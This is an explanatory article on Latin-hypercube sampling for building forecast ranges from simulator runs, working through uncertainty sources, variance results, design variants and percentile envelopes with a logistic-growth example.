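# Latin-hypercube sampling of simulator parameters: what the resulting forecast ranges capture and what they miss

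## What does a forecast range from many simulator runs mean?

Latin-hypercube sampling is a method for choosing the settings at which to run a computer model when some of those settings are uncertain and only a limited number of runs is practical. A forecaster runs the model once for each chosen combination of settings and reports the spread of the outputs as a range. Engineers, environmental scientists and some people who forecast AI progress use this method.

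A good reason to report a range instead of a single number is that a single run gives only one of many answers the same model could have given. Volodina and Challenor (2021) point out in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* that changing one input will change the output, even if the change stays within that input's error bounds. How much we can learn about the world from the range depends on what the forecaster varied between runs and what stayed the same in all of them.

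### The simulator and its settings

A simulator is a computer model that turns input settings into a predicted output. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, uses the word for both the equations and the program that solves them, and treats the simulator as a mathematical function. Here, that function is y = f(x, θ), where y is the predicted output, x is the known conditions of the case, such as a date or the dimensions of a part, and θ is the parameters, which are numerical settings whose right values are uncertain. The equations, variables and causal links make up the model structure, which stays the same when the parameter values change.

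A small example will serve throughout. A stock, which could be the fish in a lake or the machines in use in some industry, starts at 10 units and follows logistic growth: it grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off as it nears a ceiling. Its size after t years is

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/10 − 1)e^(−rt)),

where r is the growth rate per year and K is the ceiling. At t = 0 the exponential equals 1 and the formula gives back the starting value of 10. As t grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and y approaches K. The forecaster wants the size of the stock at year 20, but knows only that r lies between 0.15 and 0.25 a year and that K lies between 500 and 1,500. With r = 0.2 and K = 1,000 the exponential is e^(−4), or about 0.018, and the forecast is about 355.

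Here θ is the pair (r, K), and x is the date and the starting stock. The structure is everything else the formula assumes, including that there is one ceiling, that it stays constant for twenty years, and that r is the same in year 3 as in year 17. The formula has no parameters for varying these assumptions.

Which inputs count as parameters is partly a convention. Rougier (2009), in *Notes on statistical modelling for complex systems*, uses "parameter" for quantities such as the coefficients in the equations and excludes starting values and outside influences. Other writers count every uncertain input. A forecaster who doubts the starting value of 10 can treat it as a third parameter. The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012), part of an American report on the reliability of complex models, recommends describing uncertain initial conditions with parameters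 and passing them through the simulator like the rest.

A probabilistic forecast requires an input distribution as well as parameter ranges. The forecaster chooses this distribution, which sets how probable the different values within the ranges are. In the example, every value within each range is equally probable, and r and K vary independently.

### Forward to a forecast, backward from data

Forward uncertainty quantification turns a probability distribution over a simulator's inputs into one over its outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Engineering Thermal-Hydraulics*, a thesis chapter on simulating heat and coolant in reactors, describes the usual steps. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws many combinations from the joint distribution, runs the code on each one and summarises the outputs. The analyst then compares the resulting range with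 a safety limit. The inputs can include physical parameters and the conditions of an imagined accident, such as the size of a break that lets coolant escape.

If p(θ) is the input distribution, the average forecast is

E[y] = ∫ f(x, θ) p(θ) dθ,

and the runs approximate this integral by a plain average over the sampled settings. The same runs also give the forecast envelope, which is the range of outputs at each time spanned by all runs, or by a stated central share of them, such as the middle 90%. Random draws are the simplest way to pick the settings; Latin-hypercube sampling spreads a small number of them more evenly.

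Calibration works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from measurements of the real system and looks for parameter values at which the simulator reproduces them. This is an inverse problem, and it may have more than one answer. Suppose someone had measured the example's stock every year for the first five years. While the stock is small, it grows very nearly as 10e^(rt), which does not depend on the ceiling, K. The measurements would therefore narrow the plausible range of r considerably but leave K almost unconstrained.

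Astronomers have met the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation*, Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010) calibrated a simulator with 16 poorly known parameters against the observed brightness of galaxies. Trying just five values of each parameter in every combination would have taken about 10^11 runs and more than 10^8 years of processor time. They instead used an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to a limited number of runs, to rule out all but 0.26% of the original parameter volume. Even so, the settings that some of the same researchers had published in 2006 were one choice from a wide range of settings that matched the brightness data equally well.

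The input distribution links the two directions. Forward runs of the same simulator over the original 16 ranges and over the surviving 0.26% could produce very different envelopes, so a reader has to know where the input ranges came from. In the logistic example, they are assumptions not based on data.

Calibration can also discard uncertainty when researchers find the best-fitting parameters and then forecast as though those values were known. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) objected to this common practice in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, which much of the later statistical work builds on. Their method keeps the uncertainty about the parameters that remains after fitting, and tries to correct for faults in the simulator that the data reveal. They tried it on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

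### Six sources of uncertainty

Kennedy and O'Hagan also sorted the reasons a simulator's forecast may miss into six kinds, and their list is still the common starting point. Berger and Smith (2019), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an engineering study that can illustrate all six. A team drove a test car seven times over a road with two potholes and recorded the forces on its suspension. The team then ran a simulator of the same drive at 65 settings, chosen by a Latin-hypercube design. Each setting combined seven suspension characteristics with two damping parameters, which represent energy losses.

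| Source | What is uncertain | Example from the suspension study |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | The right value of a setting | Nobody knows the exact size of the two damping losses |
| Model inadequacy | The gap between the real system's average behaviour and the output at the right settings | The simulated force at a pothole is off even with the right damping |
| Residual variability | What the real system will do when the stated conditions are the same | The same car meets the same pothole twice and the forces differ |
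| Parametric variability | Inputs that differ from case to case and that the forecaster leaves open | Cars of one design leave the factory with slightly different suspensions |
| Observation error | The gap between a measurement and the true quantity | A sensor misreads the force |
| Code uncertainty | The output at settings that nobody has run | After 65 runs, the output at a 66th setting is still a guess |

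Kennedy and O'Hagan define model inadequacy using the real system's average behaviour because a process with some randomness will sometimes depart from any fixed prediction, and they did not want to count those departures as simulator error. In a passage reproduced in UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, they also ask what makes an imperfect simulator's "true" parameter values true, since no values give perfect predictions. Rougier calls the issue subtle and notes that almost all scientific practice goes ahead as if correct values existed. Berger and Smith suggest that when no setting of an imperfect simulator fits, the parameter is arguably "not uncertain but indefinite", because there is no true value to find.

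Residual variability and observation error are easy to distinguish in theory but hard to separate in data. In the suspension study, a single error term covered the difference between each recorded force curve and the real process. The two separate cleanly only in special cases. For example, *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022) describes the calibration of a partly random simulator against the output of another simulation. No instrument was involved, so there was no observation error, but the simulator's own randomness remained.

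Specialists also disagree about what counts as code uncertainty. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers nuclear engineering, it is zero when the analyst runs the original simulator instead of an emulator. O'Hagan sees it in any estimate from a finite sample of runs, since a different sample would give a somewhat different answer. His view is more useful for envelopes because, with a few dozen runs, the outermost curves depend on which settings happened to be in the design.

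A list of uncertainties should also include computational errors. Most simulators solve their equations approximately, on a grid or in time steps, and the nuclear survey counts the resulting error as part of model uncertainty because the two are hard to tell apart. The National Research Council treats numerical accuracy separately and adds programming mistakes, which it considers normal in any complex code.

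A forecast range built by varying a simulator's parameters reflects only some of the sources of uncertainty. It includes parameter uncertainty, and it also includes parametric variability if the forecaster samples the inputs that differ from case to case. Observation error affects the forecast only indirectly, when noisy measurements have helped to set the input ranges. The forecast range leaves out model inadequacy, as well as residual variability unless the simulator itself has a random element.

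### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty can also be classified, separately from the six sources, as aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge). With aleatory uncertainty, the outcome varies from one occasion to the next, and further study of past occasions will not reveal the next outcome. O'Hagan's example of epistemic uncertainty is the permeability of a particular block of soil in a groundwater model, which has a definite value that the model's user does not know. More measurement can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as it can for the width of a river, the example in TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a teaching page for engineers.

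Residual variability counts as chance, and model inadequacy and code uncertainty count as lack of knowledge. Uncertain inputs can count as either, depending on the forecast. For example, the seven suspension characteristics of the one car the team tested had fixed values that the team did not know, but for the next car off the production line those values vary by chance.

O'Hagan argues that almost all the uncertainty in simulator outputs is lack of knowledge, because a forecast usually concerns one specific case. He notes that even a simulator that uses random numbers becomes a deterministic function once the analyst treats the random seed as another input.

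Because of this distinction, identical envelopes can mean different things. Suppose r in the logistic example is a fixed but unknown property of one lake. Then at most one of the sampled growth rates is right, the spread of the runs reflects the forecaster's ignorance, and better data would narrow it. Now suppose the forecast covers a thousand lakes whose growth rates really do vary between 0.15 and 0.25. The spread is then a prediction of how the lakes will differ from one another, and more data about r won't reduce those differences. The percentage of runs that fall inside a band, such as 90%, describes real-world frequencies only for the thousand lakes, and only if the logistic equation holds for them.

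### The "if" in front of every envelope

Rougier puts that last condition into a formula. Write Y for the real quantity and θ* for the correct parameter values. The joint uncertainty about both splits into two factors:

f(y, θ) = f(y | θ) f(θ).

The factor f(θ) describes parameter uncertainty. The factor f(y | θ) describes structural uncertainty, which is what we would still not know about the real system if we knew the correct parameters, θ*. A forecaster who samples θ, runs the simulator and reports the spread includes only parameter uncertainty. This implicitly assumes that Y exactly equals the simulator's output at θ*, which Rougier calls "a gross mistake" for complex systems.

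The National Research Council found in 2012 that analysts usually propagated uncertain inputs through the simulator and gave other sources of uncertainty substantially less attention. In the council's worked example, an aluminium rod strikes an aluminium plate at high speed, and the simulator predicts a penetration depth of about 0.7 centimetres. Before the first run, the analyst assumes that the metal flows like a compressible fluid at such pressures, so that its strength does not matter. Varying the fluid's viscosity would produce a range of depths, but every run would still treat the metal as a fluid.

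Climate models involve a similar modelling choice. They typically divide the globe into cells 100 to 300 kilometres across, which are too coarse to calculate the effect of clouds directly, so modellers approximate it. Volodina and Challenor give this approximation as a standard cause of discrepancy, the difference between the real system and the simulator run at its best parameter values.

Berger and Smith disagree about how far statistics can repair such faults, but they agree that a forecaster must make clear whether a stated uncertainty is about something in the real world or only about the next run of the model. A forecast range from parameter sampling is about the next run. It shows what follows if the model's structure and the input ranges are right.

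In the logistic example, the forecast must be stated with its conditions. The stock at year 20 has about a 90% chance of lying inside the central 90% envelope if it grows logistically from exactly 10, r and K stay constant for twenty years, and their values are equally likely to lie anywhere in the stated ranges. Raising the upper limit on K from 1,500 to 3,000 changes the envelope, even though nobody has learned anything new about the stock. If disease kills half the fish in year 12, the stock may end up far outside the envelope even if the sampling was done correctly.

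## How does Latin-hypercube sampling choose the runs?

Once a forecaster has fixed the simulator and the input distribution, they must choose which settings to run. If a run takes a second, they can make thousands of random draws, which will represent the input distribution well. If a run takes a day, they may have time for only a few dozen draws, which can easily crowd one part of a parameter's range and leave another part empty. Latin-hypercube sampling prevents such crowding and gaps in each parameter's range but not among combinations of parameters, and this difference explains most of the method's strengths and weaknesses.

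### Slicing, drawing and matching

McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a paper that dates from 1979, introduced the method for computer codes that could need several hours for one run. To choose N runs, the forecaster does the following:

1. Cut the range of each parameter into N slices of equal probability. If all values are equally probable, the slices have equal widths. For a bell-shaped distribution they are narrow in the middle and wide in the tails.
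2. Draw one value at random from each slice. Every parameter now has a list of N values.
3. Shuffle each list separately and read across. The first value on each list goes into run 1, the second into run 2, and so on.

A program usually does this on a scale from 0 to 1 and converts to real parameter values at the end. Santner, Williams and Notz (2014), in *The Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, write the value of parameter k in run i as

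θᵢₖ = Fₖ⁻¹((πₖ(i) − 1 + uᵢₖ) / N).

Here πₖ is a random reordering of the numbers 1 to N, and πₖ(i) is the slice that run i uses. The random number uᵢₖ, between 0 and 1, sets the position within the slice. Fₖ is the parameter's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of lying below a value. Its inverse, Fₖ⁻¹, turns a probability p back into a value. In the logistic example, the growth rate r is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, so the inverse is 0.15 + 0.1p. A run in the fourth of five slices with u = 0.5 has p = 0.7, so r = 0.22.

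Setting every u to 0.5 puts each value at the point that divides its slice's probability in half. With five runs, the values of r are 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. If r instead had a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.02, the same formula would give 0.174, 0.190, 0.200, 0.210 and 0.226.

When positions within the slices are random, each run on its own has the same distribution as a random draw, so the plain average of the outputs is an unbiased estimate of the average forecast. The runs differ from independent random draws only in that no two can use the same slice.

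### A five-run design

For five runs of the logistic example, each slice of r is 0.02 wide and each slice of the ceiling K is 200 wide. With midpoints and one particular shuffle, the design is:

| Run | Slice of r | r | Slice of K | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 5 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 600 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.24 | 2 | 800 |

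A grid would combine every chosen value of r with every chosen value of K. Five values of each take 25 runs, and every further parameter multiplies that number by five, which ruled out a grid for the galaxy simulator. With only four runs, a forecaster using a grid can try two values of each parameter, but learns nothing about how the output changes between those two values.

Grids also waste runs when a parameter hardly matters. The ceiling has almost no effect on the stock in its first few years, so for a forecast at year 5, the 25-run grid would produce five noticeably different answers, each five times. The five-run Latin design would produce practically the same five answers. McKay and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the method that the forecaster need not know beforehand which inputs will matter, because the design covers the full range of each one.

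In return, the grid covers combinations that the Latin design leaves out. No run in the table pairs the fastest growth with the highest ceiling, the combination that produces the largest stock.

Random draws rarely cover either parameter evenly. If five values of r are drawn at random, the probability that each of the five slices gets one is 5!/5⁵, or 3.8%, and on average 1.6 slices stay empty. The probability that both parameters are evenly covered is about 0.15%.

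### The burst-pipe experiment

McKay and colleagues tested the method on SOLA-PLOOP, a code written at Los Alamos for research on reactor safety. The code simulated the sudden rupture of a straight pipe full of water and calculated the pressure during the next 20 milliseconds. Four inputs were uncertain: the rate at which the water changes phase, a drag coefficient, the number of bubbles per unit volume and the roughness of the pipe.

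The team chose 16 settings by each of three methods: random sampling, stratified sampling and Latin-hypercube sampling. For the stratified sample, they cut the range of each of the four inputs at its median, making 2⁴ = 16 boxes, and drew one setting from each box. For the Latin-hypercube sample, they cut each range into 16 slices. They repeated the procedure 50 times and measured how much the estimated average pressure varied between repetitions.

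The standard deviation of the estimated average was roughly a quarter as large with Latin-hypercube samples as with random samples. Under random sampling, this standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so matching the Latin-hypercube result would have taken about 16 times as many runs, or 256 instead of 16. Latin-hypercube samples also gave clearly steadier estimates of the variance of the pressure than random samples did, while stratified samples did about as well as random ones.

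One code with four inputs is weak evidence for a general method, but McKay and colleagues also proved that if the output is monotonic in every input, the average output from a Latin-hypercube sample has a variance no larger than that of the average from a random sample of the same size. Monotonic means that raising one input while holding the others fixed either never lowers the output or never raises it. The same result holds for the estimated proportion of outputs below any given level.

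The proof depends on two runs never sharing a slice. If one run has a high value of some input, the other runs must on average have slightly lower values of it. So when the output is monotonic, an unusually high output in one run tends to go with slightly lower outputs in the others, and the errors partly cancel.

The logistic forecast meets the condition because it rises with both r and K. For many simulators nobody knows whether the condition holds, and Santner and colleagues doubt that analysts would often be willing to assume it. *Some Large Deviations Results for Latin Hypercube Sampling* (Drew and Homem-de-Mello, 2005) reports that Hoshino and Takemura relaxed the condition slightly in 2000 by showing that one of the inputs need not meet it.

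### Why separate effects average out and interactions do not

In 1987 Michael Stein found a result that needs no monotonicity and also shows how large the gain is. It starts by splitting the output into parts:

f(θ) = μ + Σ fⱼ(θⱼ) + interactions.

Here μ is the average output. The function fⱼ is the separate effect of input j, which is how far the average output moves from μ when input j is fixed at a given value and the other inputs vary over their distributions. Interactions are whatever remains, such as an effect of the ceiling that is strong only when growth is fast.

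Owen (1998), in *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo*, gives a small example with two inputs, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂ = 41 + 12(x₁ − ½) + 2(x₂ − ½) − 16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

The terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the average, the effect of x₁ alone, the effect of x₂ alone, and their interaction. The last three have variances of 12, 0.33 and 1.78, which add up to the total variance of 14.11.

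The average of N random runs has variance Var f / N. For a Latin-hypercube sample, as Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, state Stein's theorem, the variance is

(1/N) [Var f − Σ Var fⱼ],

apart from an error that becomes negligible compared with 1/N as N grows. The separate effects drop out and only the interactions remain. In Owen's example the variance falls from 14.11/N to 1.78/N, so the Latin sample does the work of a random sample about eight times as large.

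The separate effects contribute little to the error because the sample contains one value from every slice of every input. The average of f₁ over those values is close to its average over the whole range, which is zero by definition, regardless of how the values of x₁ and x₂ are paired. The average of an interaction does depend on the pairing. Two inputs with N slices each make N² cells, but the runs occupy only N of them, which step 3 of the algorithm picks by shuffling. The interaction therefore contributes about as much error as it would in a random sample.

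In the logistic example, the separate effects of r and K account for about 95% of the forecast's variance at year 20, and their interaction accounts for a little under 5%. With 100 runs, the estimated average would have a standard deviation of about 13.6 under random sampling and about 2.9 under Latin-hypercube sampling. Random sampling would need about 2,200 runs to match the Latin-hypercube figure.

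The remaining error comes from how the growth rates are matched with the ceilings. The true average forecast is about 358, and the five runs in the table average about 350. Matching the same midpoints so that the slowest growth goes with the lowest ceiling and the fastest with the highest gives an average of 385, and the opposite order gives 332. All three designs use every slice exactly once.

The formula does not cover small N, but Owen proved that for any output with finite variance σ², and any number of runs, the variance of the Latin-hypercube average is at most σ²/(N − 1). At worst, the method does as well as random sampling with one run fewer. A two-run design reaches this limit if, for example, the output is +1 when two inputs lie in the same half of their ranges and −1 when they lie in opposite halves. Both runs then give +1 or both give −1, so their average is always wrong by 1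 and has a variance of 1. The average of two random runs would have a variance of ½.

With five runs, the bound allows a variance up to 25% higher than that of random sampling, and with 100 runs, up to 1% higher. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, summarise the bound as a guarantee of equal or lower variance, which is slightly too strong for small samples.

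The share of the variance that comes from separate effects differs enormously between simulators. Owen cites a problem from computational finance with 360 inputs that was very nearly additive, with almost no interactions. Boschini and Gerosa found the opposite in gravitational-wave astronomy. They estimated what fraction of merging black holes a network of detectors would notice, using 15 inputs such as masses, spins and sky position, and repeated each calculation 200 times. At almost a million simulated signals per calculation, the variance with Latin-hypercube sampling was 0.96 times the variance with random sampling, a difference that was not statistically significant. Separate effects accounted for only 1.7% of the variance, interactions between pairs of inputs for 12.4%, and interactions among three or more inputs for the other 85.9%. Boschini and Gerosa still recommend a variant of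 the method for such work, since choosing the settings takes almost no computation compared with simulating the signals.

The large gain in the burst-pipe experiment therefore may not be typical. These results also concern only how well N runs estimate the simulator's own average output under the chosen input distribution.

### Designs that also cover combinations

A plain Latin hypercube can be a poor design by chance. With five runs and two parameters, there are 120 ways to match the midpoints, and two of them put all the runs on a diagonal. Weaker correlations are more common. The rank correlation between two shuffled lists averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.5 for five runs and about 0.1 for a hundred. The design in the table has a rank correlation of −0.3. A design with ten parameters has 45 pairs of lists, and some of them will probably be noticeably correlated.

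To show how this can affect an emulator, Santner and colleagues fitted two emulators of the function x₁/(1 + x₂), one to five runs on the diagonal of a square and the other to five runs in a well-spread Latin design (the design in the table, turned upside down). They compared the two at 100 points. The emulator from the well-spread design was more accurate over most of the square, and the other was better only near the diagonal, where its runs lay.

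Maximin designs avoid such accidents by making the smallest distance between any two runs as large as possible. Lin and Tang point out that this criterion, used alone, pushes runs towards the edges of the parameter space, where several of them may share nearly the same value of one parameter. In 1995 Morris and Mitchell therefore proposed looking for the best maximin design among Latin hypercubes only. In the logistic design, the closest runs are √5, or about 2.2, slices apart, compared with 1.4 on the diagonal. No other matching of the five midpoints gives a larger minimum distance, because the run with the middle ceiling is never more than two slices of K away from any other run. For larger designs, software usually has to search for a good solution and may not find the best one.

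Maximin designs are most useful for fitting emulators, whose error at a new setting depends on how far away the existing runs are. Designs based on orthogonal arrays have a firmer theoretical basis for estimating an average. An orthogonal array is a table in which every combination of levels appears equally often in any pair of columns. With nine runs, each parameter's range has nine slices, which can be grouped into thirds. The thirds of any two parameters form a three-by-three grid. A Latin hypercube built on an orthogonal array puts exactly one run in each square of that grid, while keeping one run in each slice of every parameter's range. This is possible for up to four parameters with nine runs.

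Balancing the pairs removes their interactions from the leading term of the variance:

(1/N) [Var f − Σ Var fⱼ − Σ Var fⱼₖ],

where fⱼₖ is the interaction between inputs j and k. Boschini and Gerosa checked this on an artificial function of eight inputs that consisted entirely of pairwise interactions. Plain Latin-hypercube sampling did no better than random sampling, and the version based on an orthogonal array reduced the variance. Interactions among three or more inputs still remain, which is why even this version made little difference in the black-hole problem, where the variance ratio was 0.89.

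These designs allow fewer choices for the number of runs. The construction Boschini and Gerosa use needs the square of a prime number, such as 25, 49 or 121, and the prime must be at least the number of parameters minus one, so eight parameters need at least 49 runs. Santner and colleagues mention a newer family, projection-array designs, that has similar properties and exists for any number of runs.

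### Adding runs later

All these designs require the forecaster to choose N in advance. If more computer time becomes available, adding runs usually cannot turn the old sample into a larger Latin hypercube. In an example from Santner and colleagues, two runs lie close to the middle of the range, one on each side, so they fall in different halves. Adding a third run means cutting the range into thirds, and both old runs then fall in the middle third.

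The problem disappears if the new total is a whole multiple of the original number. Going from 20 runs to 40 splits each old slice in two, and exactly one of the halves already contains a run. Midpoint designs are also easy to extend, because their values are at least one old slice apart and can never share a narrower new one. The five runs in the table could become six, eight or 15, but of these totals only 15 would keep the old values at the midpoints of their new slices.

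For other cases, Boschini, Gerosa and colleagues (2025), in *LHS in LHS*, propose accepting a sample that falls slightly short of a true Latin hypercube. To add M runs to N existing ones, their program divides each parameter's range into N + M new slices, picks M empty slices for each parameter and draws a new Latin-hypercube sample inside those. If two old runs share a slice, some other slice stays empty. They measure this imperfection with the "LHS degree", the share of all slices that contain at least one run, which equals 1 for a true Latin hypercube.

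Averaged over many trials, the degree was close to

1 − 1 / [6(1 + M/N)³],

apart from peaks at whole multiples of N, where it reached 1. Adding half as many runs as before leaves about 5% of the slices empty. Individual designs can differ from this. In one example with 20 runs and two parameters, adding eight runs gave a degree of 0.91 and adding nine gave 0.98, so one extra run was well worth its cost. Adding runs one at a time worked much worse than adding them together. The degree counts slices of single parameters only, and a design with a perfect score can still have all its runs on a diagonal. For this reason the program can also compare several possible extensions and keep the one that fills the whole space most evenly.

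### Sobol' sequences

A forecaster who expects to add runs can instead use a Sobol' sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly through the parameter space as it grows. In two dimensions, on the scale from 0 to 1, a standard version begins with (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). These four points use each quarter of each range once, so they form a Latin hypercube, and they also put one point in each quadrant of the square. The first eight points also form a Latin hypercube, as do the first 16, the first 32 and so on for every further power of two. The inverse distribution functions convert the points into parameter values as before.

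Sobol' sequences are a quasi-Monte Carlo method, which means they replace random points with evenly spread ones. For sufficiently well-behaved outputs, Owen gives an upper limit on their error proportional to (log N)^d / N, where N is the number of runs and d is the number of parameters. In the long run, this limit shrinks faster than the typical error of random sampling, which is proportional to 1/√N. But the limit grows until N reaches e^d, which is about seven runs for two parameters, 22,000 for ten and more than three million for fifteen.

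This is only an upper limit, and the methods often do better in practice. Owen reports conflicting results. One team found that the advantage over random sampling usually disappeared by about eight dimensions, while another found quasi-Monte Carlo very effective on financial problems with 360 dimensions. A likely explanation is that the financial problems depended mainly on a few inputs, or on inputs acting separately or in small groups.

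A fixed sequence also gives no estimate of its own error. Randomised versions scramble the digits of the points while keeping the points evenly spread. The forecaster can then estimate the error by repeating the calculation with several scramblings and seeing how much the answers differ. For smooth outputs, scrambling can also make the answers more accurate.

Latin-hypercube sampling works for any number of runs and parameters, even when there are more parameters than runs, which is a practical advantage with a few dozen runs and many parameters. Scrambled Sobol' points are attractive when the number of runs may double later, or when a few parameters and their interactions have most of the effect on the output. Owen describes combining the two approaches by using quasi-Monte Carlo points, such as Sobol' points, for the parameters that seem important and a Latin-hypercube sample for the rest.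 This limits the loss if the forecaster has misjudged which parameters are important.

### When the inputs are correlated

The basic algorithm shuffles each list independently, which is right only if the parameters are independent. If fast-growing stocks tend to have low ceilings, independent shuffling produces too many combinations of fast growth and a high ceiling, and the forecast envelope partly reflects stocks that rarely exist.

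Iman and Conover published the standard remedy in 1982, which changes only how the values are matched. The forecaster first makes a separate table of random scores, with one column for each parameter and the desired correlations between columns, then rearranges each parameter's list to follow the order of its scores. The largest r goes in the row with the largest score for r, and so on. Every slice still gets exactly one run, because no value has changed. In the logistic example, matching the growth rates from 0.16 to 0.24 with ceilings of 1,400, 1,200, 1,000, 600 and 800 gives a rank correlation of −0.9. Helton and Davis illustrate the technique in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty* (2002), with samples of 1,000 and rank correlations from 0 to 0.99. Setting the target correlation to zero is also useful, because it removes the accidental correlations of a plain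 shuffle.

A rank correlation, like any correlation coefficient, cannot express a strict limit, such as the rule in the black-hole problem that the lighter object in a pair can never have more mass than the heavier one. Boschini and Gerosa drew the smaller mass from a distribution that depended on the larger one. This respects the limit, but the smaller mass no longer has one value in each slice of its own overall distribution. The variance results above assume independent inputs. Aistleitner, Hofer and Tichy work out conditions under which Latin-hypercube sampling still reduces the variance when inputs depend on each other, and test them on the prices of financial options.

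### How many runs are enough?

A popular rule of thumb is ten runs per uncertain parameter. In *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008) examined when this is enough for an emulator to predict the simulator's output at new settings. They usually counted an emulator as useful if its average error was below 10% of the range of outputs. They concluded that the rule is a good starting point for a large class of problems.

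One of their examples was a simulator of chemical signalling in yeast with four uncertain inputs, for which the emulator's error hardly improved beyond 40 runs. They also measured the errors of emulators fitted to artificial simulators of varying difficulty. The number of parameters mattered less than the total sensitivity, a measure of how sharply the output changes across all the inputs together. When total sensitivity was moderate, ten runs per parameter met the 10% target. When it was high and spread over many inputs, the rule failed and extra runs helped little. In one such case with 15 parameters, halving the error would have taken about eight times as many runs.

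Real simulators can need fewer or more runs than the rule suggests. An ocean model with seven inputs needed only 36 runs for a good emulator, because about three of the inputs hardly affected the output that Loeppky and colleagues looked at most closely. A model of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs was much harder to emulate, and 12 of its first 81 runs produced no answer. After the number of successful runs was increased from 69 to 157, the largest errors for two of the outputs were still 45% and 49% of the output range, although the average errors were below 10%. The code's erratic behaviour may have caused these large errors.

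The points above don't establish how many runs are needed when a forecast range is built directly from the runs, without an emulator. When random sampling is used to estimate the average forecast, the error depends on the variance of the output and the number of runs, but not directly on the number of parameters. Twenty runs may estimate the average output of a mostly additive simulator with 30 parameters quite well. They would be of little use for estimating rare extremes, though, since on average only one of them would fall in the top 5% of outputs.

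Helton and Davis describe a large study that used far fewer than ten runs per parameter. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American underground repository for radioactive waste, had 57 uncertain parameters. The analysts drew three separate Latin-hypercube samples of 100 settings each, or fewer than two per parameter, and compared the results before pooling them.

Drawing several separate Latin-hypercube samples is a more direct way to judge whether there are enough runs than any rule of thumb. The usual formula for the error of an average, which divides the variance of the outputs by N, assumes independent runs. The runs within a Latin-hypercube sample are not independent, and for a mostly additive simulator the formula greatly overstates the error. Separate samples are independent of one another, so the real sampling error can be estimated from the differences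 between their averages. If R samples have averages m₁ to m_R and an overall average m, the estimated variance of m is Σ(mᵢ − m)² / [R(R − 1)]. The drawback is coarser slicing, since three samples of 100 cut each range into 100 slices, while one sample of 300 would cut it into 300. If the averages still differ too much for the decision, the forecaster can add another sample and keep all the earlier runs.

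## How do the runs become a forecast envelope, and which inputs drive its width?

After the last run, the forecaster has one output curve for each setting in the design and has to turn the curves into a range. The five-run design for the logistic example gives these stocks at three dates:

| Run | r | K | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1,000 | 48 | 199 | 859 |
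| 2 | 0.18 | 1,400 | 58 | 292 | 1,268 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 600 | 67 | 288 | 588 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1,200 | 85 | 488 | 1,179 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 800 | 98 | 485 | 796 |

The simplest envelope spans the lowest to the highest output at each date. At year 20, the outputs range from 199 to 488 and average 350. Their standard deviation is 130, or 116 if the forecaster divides by the number of runs instead of that number minus one.

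This range is too narrow even as a description of the simulator. The stock rises with both r and K, so it is lowest (145) with the slowest growth and lowest ceiling, and highest (749) with the fastest growth and highest ceiling. No run came close to either combination. In a very large number of runs with the same input distribution, only about 70% of the outputs would fall between 199 and 488.

Adding runs can widen a minimum–maximum range but never narrow it. With N independent random runs, the range contains on average (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the output distribution, which is 67% for five runs and 98% for 100. Two teams with the same simulator and input ranges would therefore publish different envelopes if one had computer time for more runs. Percentiles avoid this problem because they settle as runs accumulate. In the logistic example, the central 90% of outputs at year 20 settles at 180 to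 613 and the central 95% at 171 to 652. Five runs are too few to estimate either range. With 100 runs, the 95th percentile lies near the fifth-highest output.

### Percentile curves and whole trajectories

Helton and Davis show how to draw percentile curves, using a study of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the American repository for radioactive waste. One of the study's simulators calculated the gas that corrosion and microbes would produce underground over 10,000 years. At each date, the analyst takes the mean and percentiles of the values from all 100 curves in a sample, then joins each statistic across dates to form its own curve.

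The line joining the yearly values usually isn't the output of any single run. In the logistic example, run 5 has the highest stock at year 10, run 4 at year 20 and run 2 at year 40. The median comes from run 3, run 2 and run 1 in those same years. The median stock rises by 567 between years 20 and 40, but the median of the five runs' increases is 660. To get a range for growth, for a peak or for the date when the stock passes a threshold, a forecaster has to calculate that quantity for each run first and then take percentiles.

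A 90% band built date by date also contains fewer than 90% of the complete trajectories. The stock depends almost entirely on the growth rate r at year 5 and almost entirely on the ceiling K at year 100. A run with an average r and an extreme K is therefore inside the band at year 5 and outside it at year 100. Since r and K vary independently, only about 81% of the runs (0.9 × 0.9) are inside at both dates.

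### When a 90% envelope is a 90% probability

The percentiles describe the simulator's output under the chosen input distribution. They are probabilities for the real outcome only if the forecaster believes that distribution and believes the simulator would be accurate at the right settings. Helton and Davis define their input distributions as degrees of belief about where the appropriate values lie, and note that analysts often get them from a formal expert review.

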